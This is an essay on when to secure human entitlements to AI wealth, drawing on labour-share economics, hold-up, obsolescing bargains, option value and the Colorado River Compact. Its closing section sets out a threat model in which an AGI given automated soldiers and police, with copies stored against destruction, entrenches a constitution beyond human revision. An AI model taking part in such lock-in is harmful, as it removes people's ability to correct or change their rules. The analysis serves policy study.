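# When to Secure Human Entitlements to AI Wealth: The Risks of Fixing Them Too Early and Too Late

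## What is to be secured, and the two ways to mistime it

Most households live mainly on wages. Economists call artificial intelligence "transformative" if it could perform every economically valuable task better than people can. If such systems come into wide use, output may grow quickly while employers need fewer and fewer workers, and households that depend on wages will need another source of income. Proposals range from regular cash payments to shares in AI companies. Their timing matters as well as their design, because a claim on future wealth can be a poor one if it is fixed too early and impossible to obtain if it is left too late.

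Suppose a couple with two children rent a flat and have about a month's pay in the bank. One keeps the books for a building firm and the other drives a delivery van. Within ten years, both jobs are automated, along with the others they might have moved to. The economy produces more than before, but the couple have few ways to claim a share of it. In most countries, unemployment insurance pays for a limited time and presumes that the recipient will find another job. Their pensions depend largely on contributions from wages they no longer earn. They own almost no shares, so they receive almost none of the profits from automation. The state or the machines' owners may choose to help, but no one is obliged to pay them a continuing income.

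They lack an entitlement, which is a standing claim to income, services or assets that does not depend on working. Public health care counts in countries that provide it to every resident. A universal basic income (regular cash from the state to everyone) or universal basic capital (a holding of income-producing assets for each person) would also count. A one-off cheque does not count, and neither does a benefit that stops when the claimant turns down a job.

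### Why a falling labour share raises inequality

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. Capital here means everything else that produces, such as factories, data centres, software and rented housing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society without any sudden AI takeover, reports that the labour share in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century. American wages and benefits came to $15.7 trillion in 2025, according to official statistics cited in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026).

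The ability to work is spread more evenly than capital. Everyone has one brain and the same number of hours in the day, which limits how far skills and pay can differ, but an owner of capital can keep adding to it without limit and leave it to heirs. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a US Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Both figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, which adds that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. As of 2022, about 42% of Americans held no stocks.

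In a hypothetical economy of ten people, output is 100. Wages take 60, split equally among the ten, and one of them owns all the capital and collects the other 40. The owner has 46 and everybody else has 6, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36. If the labour share falls from 60% to 10% with output unchanged, the owner has 91, the others have 1 each, and the Gini rises to 0.81. Inequality rises only because a larger share of income goes to capital, since skills and the ownership of capital haven't changed. If automation also multiplies output by ten, wages come to 10 each, and the nine are better off than they were at the start, although the Gini is still 0.81. So a falling labour share makes incomes less equal, but whether it makes wage earners poorer depends on how much output grows.

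Growiec and colleagues put the same reasoning into a formula. Leave aside the income of AI software itself, which in their model tends to zero in the long run, and write *k* for capital's share of income and 1 − *k* for labour's. The inequality of what people bring to the economy is then

V = *k*² V_K + (1 − *k*)² V_H + 2*k*(1 − *k*) C

V_K and V_H measure how unequally people hold capital and skills. Each is the variance of a logarithm, so doubling everyone's holdings leaves it unchanged. C measures how far people with more capital also have more skill. As *k* approaches 1, the terms containing 1 − *k* vanish and V becomes V_K, so how people fare relative to one another depends only on who owns the capital.

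Trammell and Patel estimate that in that limit the US income Gini would rise to around 0.75 if everyone held the same mix of assets. But the poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little from a leap in automation. Company stock should gain a good deal more, and the Gini of its ownership appears to be well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel offer 0.95 as an illustrative figure for the income Gini after full automation. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

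All of this depends on how far AI automates work. If AI remains a tool that people must operate, or if it automates some essential tasks and leaves others to humans, labour moves into the work that machines cannot do, where it is scarce and well paid. Growiec and colleagues find that in both scenarios labour keeps a substantial share of income, and inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its earlier level. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even increase in such a world. A milder version of the problem could still arise well short of full automation. In *Uneven Growth*, a 2021 theoretical paper, automation raises the returns to wealth and makes stagnant wages at the bottom more likely. But the case for replacing most wage income rests on a forecast, and a legislature that acts now would do so before knowing whether the forecast is right.

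### Leverage, lock-in and the parties to be bound

Whether the couple can obtain an entitlement depends largely on their leverage, meaning what a group can withhold to get better terms. Working people can withhold work, votes, consent and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts and voting among the ways people deliberately steer the economy and the state. They put more weight on the less visible fact that economies and states have so far needed human labour to function. On their account, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

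Lock-in means that a rule or a distribution of power becomes very hard to change for a long time. A constitutional clause that only a large majority can amend is close to a locked-in rule. A distribution of power would be locked in if, for example, a few firms or families owned nearly everything productive and could defeat any attempt to change that. This could happen without anyone writing a rule.

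An entitlement has to bind somebody, and some parties could escape the obligation more easily than others. States are the obvious candidates. They would have to raise the money, pay it out, and not repeal the promise when it became expensive. AI companies could be bound to hand over shares or part of their profits. Owners of capital more generally would have to accept lower returns, but Growiec and colleagues note that without international coordination they would have an incentive to take their capital abroad, and also to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy. A country whose AI services are foreign-owned has a further difficulty, because the profits go to people outside its jurisdiction.

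Whatever the present generation fixes will also bind future voters, including the couple's children, who will have had no say in it. The couple would have little security if future voters could easily cancel the promise, but making it impossible to cancel would prevent those voters from making a large decision for themselves.

All of these arrangements presuppose a working legal order, and so does the gloomy forecast. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi points out that the prediction of endlessly growing fortunes assumes that private property claims will still be respected however large they grow. The couple's entitlement would be a similar claim, and probably a weaker one, since its holders would have less to defend it with.

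### Too early and too late

Suppose that in 2027 a legislature promised every adult an income. Because AI companies seemed to be where the new money was, it funded the promise with a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models, whose providers meter text in small units called tokens. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, this tax reduces inequality in the short run but fails later. Software can spread to all the available machines almost at once, so hardware such as chips and robots becomes the scarce factor and earns nearly all the income. The token tax then falls on a vanishing part of the economy. The mistake would do little harm if lawmakers could easily switch to a tax on hardware, but people might have to live with it for decades if lawmakers had written the token tax into a constitution or a treaty among many states.

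An early rule can also entrench those who already hold power. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake in their businesses partly as insurance against regulation. Once millions of households receive a dividend from particular companies, a government cuts its own voters' income if it regulates those companies strictly or lets a competitor ruin them.

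Now suppose the legislature instead waits until it knows whether software or hardware earns the money. By then it may know exactly what a good entitlement looks like. But the couple have lost their jobs, a strike by people like them would stop nothing, and the treasury collects most of its revenue from a few companies that can threaten to leave. Those who would have to pay for the entitlement no longer need anything from those who would receive it. They might still agree to pay. Governments support young children, who have very little to withhold, and the couple would presumably still have their votes. But the couple would be relying on generosity, or on elections continuing to matter, when they had few means of securing either.

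Acting early and waiting both risk lock-in, though people mostly use the word to argue for delay. A legislature that acts in 2027 may lock in a rule, but if it waits, a distribution of power may become locked in meanwhile. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know more and have reflected longer. It answers that some agreements that benefit all sides are possible only while the outcome is unknown.

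There may be no date that avoids both errors. People could lose most of their leverage before anyone knows which rule would work, in which case any date would be too early to choose the rule well or too late to bargain for it effectively.

### A promise, its terms, and the power to change it

Governments and companies are already facing this choice. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). In June senior US officials were reportedly considering equity stakes in AI companies (Chen, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, 2026). The same month Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework, introduced in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Senator Bernie Sanders put forward the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion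 AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In a July survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). These proposals came before any mass unemployment: the US rate was 4.3% in early June (Fortune, 2026), so most of the people they are meant to protect still had jobs and could bargain by withholding their labor.

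Arguments about such plans often conflate three questions: whether anyone has made a promise, whether its terms are good, and whether anyone can change it afterwards. One announcement shows how much the answers can differ. On 18 October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

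The 5% is promised, conditional on a vote. The commitment on the rest is weaker because the board keeps its discretion. The terms are mostly open. Anthropic says it might explore large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to specific populations, but it names no recipients, and the couple in the rented flat could not claim a share from the fund. Whatever good it does, the fund as announced creates no entitlement. It is also modest next to the problem. At $1.5 trillion, the lower of the reported company valuations that Diamandis gives, 5% is worth $75 billion, less than two days of American wages and benefits.

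Anthropic chose a wholly owned company as the legal form so that it could move between different kinds of giving. This flexibility lets it correct a poor choice of recipients, but also lets it drop a good one.

A promise can also have good terms but fail to last. A parliament can enact a generous basic income by ordinary statute, for example, and the next parliament can repeal it. The token tax in the constitution has the opposite fault, because it lasts but its terms are poor.

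Separating the questions narrows the dispute about timing. People who urge delay often object to terms that nobody will be able to revise, and some of them might accept an early promise that left the percentage or the tax base for later. People who urge haste usually want the promise made while citizens can still insist on one, and need not care much about the exact formula. The two sides would still disagree about the power to make changes. A legislature with that power can use it to repair a faulty entitlement or to cut a sound one, and its choice will depend on how much leverage the recipients still have at the time.

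## How people's bargaining power could decline

People can lose bargaining power by handing over what the other side wants before they get anything in return, or because the other side finds a substitute. Both could happen to the couple in the rented flat if records of their past work helped train the software that replaces them. Economists analysed the danger of contributing first in the 1970s and 1980s, while trying to explain why some firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them.

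### Hold-up

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a publisher who hires a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press's owner just breaks even, because running it costs $1,500 a day and the machine itself works out at $4,000 a day. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner will probably accept, because the offer covers the running costs and refusing it won't recover the money spent on the machine. The publisher then gains almost $2,000 a day at the owner's expense.

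This is hold-up, which means demanding new terms from a partner who has already contributed and cannot take the contribution back. It requires a contribution that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it, and a contract that has gaps or costs too much to enforce. A press owner is safe if ten local publishers would hire the press at the full price. Here, the owner can choose among many publishers before installing the press, but afterwards only one will pay the full price. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose work Klein and colleagues build on, called the resulting behaviour "small numbers opportunism".

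Hold-up can also work in the other direction. A newspaper publisher has to get tomorrow's paper out on time, so the owner of the press can pretend it has broken down and ask for more money. A court might eventually rule against the owner, but the publisher cannot wait for the ruling.

A contract that protects one side may expose the other. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Fisher could then safely invest in specialised stamping machines, since its customer could not threaten to go elsewhere. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew far faster than either side had expected. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors came to regard the price as much too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to the assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.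 A token tax written into a constitution would have the same weakness as the pricing formula, because it too would be fixed before anyone knew how the industry would develop.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) assume that contracts leave gaps because listing everything that might matter in advance is costly. In their model, whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in any situation the contract does not cover. They call these powers residual rights of control. For example, if a book sells unexpectedly well and the contract doesn't mention a further print run, the owner of the press can refuse to print more copies.

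In their model, the parties sign a contract and invest, then later learn what needs doing and renegotiate. They always reach an efficient deal, and Grossman and Hart assume they split the gain from it equally. But the prospect of renegotiating distorts the earlier investments, because each party's payoff will depend partly on what it would get if the talks broke down, even though they never do break down. Applied to AI, this would mean that people who expect poor treatment later have reason to oppose data centres and withhold their data now. That would hurt the companies too, so they might gain from making a promise they could not easily break.

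### From 40 to 5

A small example shows how leverage affects what people receive. People and the owners of AI systems together produce 100. Without people's cooperation the owners could still produce *d*, while people alone could produce nothing. Cooperation therefore adds 100 − *d*. If the two sides split this gain equally, people get

(100 − *d*)/2

and the owners get the remainder. At *d* = 20, people receive 40 and the owners 60. At *d* = 90, people receive 5 and the owners 95. Total output is the same and so is the rule for dividing the gain. People receive less only because the owners can do more without them.

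Better machines raise *d*, and so do contributions that people cannot withdraw. If a model has already been trained on the bookkeeper's old accounts, the owners keep the benefit even if she refuses to cooperate further.

Suppose the two sides agree, while *d* is still 20, that people will always receive 40 and the owners will keep 60. Once *d* exceeds 60, the owners would earn more by producing alone than by honoring the agreement. At *d* = 90, breaking it gains them 30, or 35 if they then make a new deal with people using the formula above. For the agreement to hold, something such as a court, an electorate or the loss of future business must make breaking it cost the owners at least that much.

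The threat of losing future business keeps most companies honest with each other, but it works badly on owners who expect to need nothing more from people after some date. Klein and colleagues point out that the arrangement breaks down if the relationship has a known last period. Nothing deters cheating in that period, so partners who foresee this will not trust each other in the period before it or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Klein and colleagues suggest bringing in a third party that will still be there at the end, such as a government that enforces the promise. They also note that a firm with a valuable name may behave well towards a departing partner because it could sell that name to somebody else.

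The example is crude and assumes equal division. Growth can make up for a smaller share, as it can with wages. If output rises to 1,000 and the owners could produce 900 alone, people receive 50, which is half the absolute gap between output with them and output without them. Owning property would also help people. If they could produce 6 without the owners, they would get 8 instead of 5 at *d* = 90.

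### The obsolescing bargain in mining and oil

Mining companies met this problem decades ago. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain, an agreement whose terms worsen for one side because its bargaining power falls after it signs. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how this happens. A foreign company gets good terms on entry because it can choose among several countries and has skills that the host country lacks. It then builds mines and smelters that it cannot move. Local people learn the skills, and the government begins to resent the profits going abroad. The government raises taxes or adds conditions, and may eventually take the whole business.

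Many governments did this. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, uses a count of 598 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1985, most of them in the 1970s. All the firms that a government forced foreign owners to give up in one industry in one year count as one act. In 1971, Chile nationalised the copper holdings of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott, which had built up allies in Chile and abroad, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

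The number of expropriations fell sharply after 1980. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (1994), which extends the count for less developed countries, found that the decline continued. This does not show that the old bargains had become safe, because one reason for the decline, according to the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, was that governments had already taken almost all the most sensitive mining and oil businesses by 1976. He also thought that memories of colonial rule were fading, that governments had learned to control foreign firms by regulation, and that they needed foreign capital after the oil shocks.

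Kennedy doubts that bargaining power was the main cause. Of the more than 300 governments in the countries studied, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts. Most had come to power in countries that depended heavily on foreigners, usually after colonial rule, and 16 had done so by force. On this view, they were rejecting foreign control and cared little whether the terms had become unfavourable. The two explanations are partly compatible. Governments have the opportunity to seize mines because mines cannot be moved, but many governments with that opportunity did not take it.

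The model has done less well outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues review tests in manufacturing, where companies often kept their bargaining power by bringing in new technology that the host country could not easily copy. In Mexico, foreign car makers gained bargaining power after they arrived because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Even some oil companies kept their bargaining power. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, they moved rigs out of the country, cancelled investments, enlisted the US government and defeated the policy.

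Investors also found legal protection. In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue that mining companies face a hold-up problem, which a treaty can overcome by restricting the host's power to change the terms. They add that a few poor countries may "tip" all the others into signing such treaties, leaving them all worse off. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that because investors can now resist renegotiation, a government has to get the original contract right and provide in it for what may happen later.

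This history is fairly encouraging about whether entitlements can be enforced. Investors with little leverage of their own have kept the terms they were promised because someone else would enforce them or would suffer if the host country broke them. But a treaty also makes bad terms as hard to change as good ones.

### Who stands in the investor's place?

In Vernon's account, the mining company contributes first, and the state then gains power over it. With AI, people are largely in the company's position. They supply data, and through their governments they provide subsidies, land and connections to the electricity grid. They also tolerate job losses on the understanding that everyone will eventually be better off. Any payment would come later, and unlike the mining company, they have no contract.

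These contributions differ in how hard they are to take back. A company that has trained a model on somebody's writing does not need that writing again, and a government cannot recover a subsidy unless it attached conditions. But a data centre connected to the grid needs power every day, so the state can still threaten to charge more for it. Companies also need continuing public tolerance, since voters can turn against automation after it has begun. Hold-up is therefore a serious danger when people give something once, but less so when companies need a continuing supply.

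The bargain can also shift in the people's favour over time. Once a company has built a data centre, it cannot move the building, its cooling plant or its power lines, and the state where the data centre stands can tax it much as Chile could tax a copper mine. In this respect, AI companies closely resemble the investors Vernon described. A government might do better to wait until they have built before demanding a share.

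That strategy has limits. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so their owner must keep replacing them and can respond to a high tax by putting the replacements elsewhere. A model's software can also be moved even when the building cannot. The companies' bargaining position may end up between that of a mine and a Mexican car plant. And a state's power over a company helps people like the couple only if the state uses it on their behalf.

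### Why states and firms may need people less

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can affect who stays in power. A government that lives on income tax has good reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more. A technology company offers free meals because it wants to keep its engineers. If AI does the work more cheaply, governments and companies lose the financial reason to spend money on people. In Drago and Laine's example, parents may still want human teachers, but the state will have less to gain by paying for the school.

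Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from such resources, does not need a productive population to fund itself. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its government revenue from oil, whereas corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine expect governments that tax AI companies to move towards the Saudi pattern.

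Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that rentier states can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and both had been autocracies since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. Norway draws about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has one of the most generous welfare states in the world. It was already an established democracy when it found oil.

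So a government that no longer needs people financially can still provide for them if it has another reason to. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken those other reasons at the same time. Governments have needed soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders, and officials, who apply the law with some discretion. Even dictators have had to consider the risk of an uprising. Automated surveillance and weapons could reduce all these checks. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

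Kulveit and colleagues raise a further objection to redistribution through the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, it protects households from the companies but makes them dependent on the government. The state would support citizens whose taxes once funded it, which would give it economic leverage over them. Who controls an entitlement therefore matters as well as how large it is. But a household with no income would depend on others even more, so the objection does not justify going without an entitlement.

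Competition may also push companies and states to replace people. A company that keeps expensive staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that uses human officers may fear a rival that has automated its army. Drago and Laine think a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income might fall behind other states. All this could happen without anyone intending harm, but the argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all these roles and that governments respond mainly to such incentives.

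### Existing transfers to people who do not work

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) suggests that this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour the market does not value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. If bargaining power depended only on usefulness to employers, these payments should have disappeared long ago.

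Trammell and Ho also explain how such payments could continue in a world where a few people own the machines. Today a rich person who evades tax faces a legal system that other rich people pay for. Each of them pays partly because the others would enforce the law against anyone who stopped. This arrangement can last indefinitely even if the recipients have nothing to withhold. But Trammell and Ho concede that it is fragile, since a shock or a new understanding among the wealthy could upset it, and they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee.

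State pensions refute the claim that support must end when people's labour loses its value, but it is less clear how far the comparison carries over to full automation. Workers who pay for state pensions expect to grow old, and most have parents who are already old. The owners of AI companies would not similarly expect to become poor. They might also face a much larger cost, because today a working majority supports the people who cannot work, while after full automation a small group of owners might have to support nearly everybody. But the elderly are a minority of voters in most countries, whereas people without wages would be a large majority and should do rather well in elections, if elections still decide who governs. The comparison fits promises made by states better than those made by companies, as the history of company pensions suggests.

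### Which leverage would fade first

Work would probably be the first source of bargaining power to weaken, but it may become more valuable before it does. In a simplified simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People who do the last essential tasks are scarce, and a strike by them could stop much of production. But they would be a shrinking group, and they might use their leverage only for themselves. Other workers would lose their leverage without any dramatic event. Drago and Laine expect large office-based employers to stop recruiting juniors before they dismiss anyone, and people who were never hired cannot strike. They also expect robots to lag behind office software, in which case bookkeepers would lose leverage before van drivers.

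Consumer boycotts and refusals to pay income tax also give people leverage, but both depend on wages and would lose force as wages fell. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, so companies now have good reason to care about their customers. But most households spend what they earn, so without wages they would have little spending to withhold. They would also owe little income tax that they could refuse to pay.

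Military service should remain a source of bargaining power somewhat longer, because replacing soldiers requires machines that can act in the physical world and that a government trusts with weapons. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, count the need for motivated soldiers among the reasons states extended political rights. Military service already gives ordinary people less bargaining power in the many rich countries that no longer rely on mass conscription. The remaining power comes mostly from the ability of soldiers and police to disobey. People would rarely notice its loss in ordinary times, but a government that could rely on automated forces would find it easier to ignore an election.

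People will probably keep the legal right to vote even after most jobs are automated. Their votes might have more influence at first, because millions of people would want the same thing and have no other way to get it. Votes would then lose influence if companies gained control of the political parties, or if the government no longer feared the consequences of ignoring election results.

Tax jurisdiction, a state's legal power to tax what happens within its borders, could also give people bargaining power after their work no longer does. In countries with many data centres, this power may grow for a while as companies build more of them. Elsewhere it would be weaker from the start. A country that buys its AI services from abroad can threaten to close its market, but that market is worth less to foreign companies once the country's households have lost their wages. Trammell and Ho note that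 shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company moves, whereas a tax authority may lose its revenue. The couple can withhold their work themselves, but only a government can levy a tax, and they would need their votes to have any say in how it spends the money.

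## What is gained by waiting

If people's bargaining power is likely to decline, they need a good reason to put off a settlement. Economists call one such reason option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about wild land. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot get the valley back, but if it waits ten years, it can still build the dam. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

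Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory either now or next year holds something like a call option, which is a right to buy a share at a set price. This option is valuable because the firm can see whether the price of its product rises or falls before deciding whether to build. According to the OECD, options have this kind of value when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and delay brings new information.

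### A constitutional token tax, now or later

Suppose a legislature wants to write a token tax into the constitution and pay the proceeds to households. It can act now or wait ten years, by which time everyone will know whether software or hardware earns most of the money from AI. Both look equally likely. During the first ten years, the tax would bring households 10. After that, it would bring them 100 if software earns most of the money. If hardware does, the tax would raise almost nothing but still make AI services more expensive, and households would lose 60.

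| Choice | Software earns the money | Hardware earns the money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the tax in the constitution now | 110 | −50 | 30 |
| Wait, then decide | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pass an ordinary law now and repeal it if it fails | 110 | 10 | 60 |

Waiting brings 50 on average, compared with 30 for the constitutional tax and 0 for doing nothing. Waiting does better because the legislature then adopts the tax only if it works.

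Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general formula. Let B₁ be the later benefit with the rule and B₀ the later benefit without it. Then

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is what the legislature can expect if it chooses after learning the facts, which is 50 here. The second is what it can expect if it has to choose today for the later period, which is 20. The option value is therefore 30. To obtain it, the legislature gives up the 10 that the tax would have brought in the first ten years, so it gains 20 overall by waiting. The option value can never be negative, because choosing the best action in each case cannot do worse on average than choosing one action for every case. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

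Dixit and Pindyck measure it slightly differently, by comparing the best plan that allows waiting with the best plan that does not, which gives 50 − 30 = 20. Fisher presents the two measures as equivalent, but in this example they agree only if the tax brings nothing in the first period.

The last row of the table, where the legislature can easily repeal the tax, matters most for entitlements. In that case, acting now beats waiting because households collect the first 10 and avoid the later loss. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid terms that nobody can change, but not early promises in general. However, a law that is easy to repeal gives households less security. The figure of 50 for waiting also depends on the legislature still being able to pass the tax in ten years, which is doubtful if people lose their leverage in the meantime.

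### When nobody agrees on the odds

The example used a probability of one half, but there may be no good reason to choose that number or any other. Economists speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. *Betting on Humans* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) treats AI's effect on work as deeply uncertain. It says nobody can know which industries and age groups AI will affect, or whether the profits will go to AI developers, chip makers, or ordinary firms that need fewer staff.

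Without agreed odds, the legislature cannot calculate a single option value, but it may still be able to decide. If *p* is the probability that software earns the money, the constitutional tax is worth 160*p* − 50 and waiting is worth 100*p*, so waiting is better if *p* is below five-sixths (about 83%). Legislators whose estimates ranged from 20% to 80% could all vote to wait without settling their disagreement. Those who cared only about avoiding the worst result would also wait, since households could lose 50 under the tax but nothing by waiting.

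Waiting has this advantage only if the legislature learns something during the ten years. If it knew no more at the end than it does today, waiting would be worth 20 and the tax 30. Leicht and Ball warn that the early stages of lasting job losses would look much like the disruption that accompanies any industrial revolution. They therefore want governments to improve their labour statistics and obtain data from AI companies on how customers use their models. Better measurement makes waiting more valuable because the legislature gets its answer sooner.

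A less specialised rule can also reduce the need to wait. Leicht and Ball would raise the ordinary corporate income tax because corporations of some kind will probably receive the money. Suppose such a tax brought households 10 in the first period and 90 afterwards, whether software or hardware did better. Fixing it now would bring them 100 in total. Waiting would bring them 100 if software did better and the legislature chose the token tax, and 90 if hardware did better and it chose the corporate tax. Waiting would therefore never bring in more, whatever the odds of each outcome. The legislature would give up a little money in one case but would no longer need to guess. It would still depend on corporations earning their profits where it could tax them.

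### The Colorado River Compact of 1922

In November 1922, seven American states divided the water of the Colorado River, which now supplies about 40 million people, without agreeing on how much it carried. Their negotiators, chaired by Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year in perpetuity to each of two basins, the Upper (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot. The upper states also promised not to reduce the flow downstream below 75 million acre-feet in any ten-year period.

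*Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, in the earth-science magazine Eos, traces the figure of 7.5 million acre-feet a year to a compromise. One side started from 8.2 million, half of an assumed average flow of 16.4 million, and the upper states wanted 6.5 million. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total promised to 16.5 million. The river has carried much less, averaging 14.6 million from 1906 to 2024 and only 12.4 million since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026).

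Kuhn and Fleck (2019), in *Science be Dammed*, call it "largely a myth" that the negotiators did their best with the record they had. That record covered about 18 years that happened to be wet, which is why the overestimate is usually put down to bad luck. Eugene Clyde La Rue, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, had already arrived at a lower estimate. He used upstream gauges and extended the record backwards using the water level of the Great Salt Lake, which gave an average of 15.0 million acre-feet for 1895 to 1920. He wrote to Hoover about the problem and received a thank-you note. Kuhn and Fleck also report that in 1923, five years before Congress approved the Compact, his colleague Herman Stabler produced figures that suggest an average of 14.3 million.

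More time would not necessarily have produced a better agreement, because the negotiators had access to better information and preferred the higher estimate, which made it easier to satisfy everybody. They included a clause for reopening the division after about forty years, but its purpose was to share out a further surplus. Kuhn and Fleck, in *Episode 17*, remark that people almost never discuss this clause today, although it was essential to reaching agreement in 1922. The negotiators did not provide for dividing the river again if it turned out to be smaller than they thought.

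Delay would also have had disadvantages. Under the western doctrine of prior appropriation, whoever uses water first has the stronger claim to it, so the slower-growing states had reason to settle before California took more. The Compact also opened the way for Hoover Dam. An early agreement may well have been worthwhile, and the worst mistake was to promise fixed amounts from an unknown total. When the upper states divided their portion in 1948, they used percentages because they did not know how much water would be left after they met their downstream obligations.

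Governments have since managed the shortage with temporary operating rules and left the Compact in place. The main rules, from 2007 and 2019, were due to expire in 2026, and the seven states could not agree on replacements. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) therefore set broad limits for 2027 to 2036, within which the department expects to issue new guidelines about every two years. When the department issued the decision in August, the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1963. The first guidelines cut deliveries to the Lower Basin by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Under the lower states' proposed split, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet of that, according to the department's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

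Nevada sued, and in October Arizona asked to join the case (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (Edwards, 2026) describes a similar motion from the Central Arizona Project, which supplies water to the most populated parts of the state and argues that the federal plan disregards the Compact. Water users are still going to court, 104 years after the Compact, because they were promised more water than the river can supply.

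### Why a mistake might last longer than a century

The states and Congress could still replace the Compact if they all agreed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make some future rules much harder to escape. They consider what has upset regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies or social changes that favoured different values, and rebellion. Advanced AI might allow a government to prevent all of these.

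William MacAskill describes how this could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of automated soldiers and police. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all, and periodically restarts the original version to ask it whether later versions still follow the original aims. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two countries could bind each other by treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AIs would do. A token tax protected like this could outlast everyone who wanted to change it, whereas today judges might reinterpret it or officials might quietly stop collecting it.

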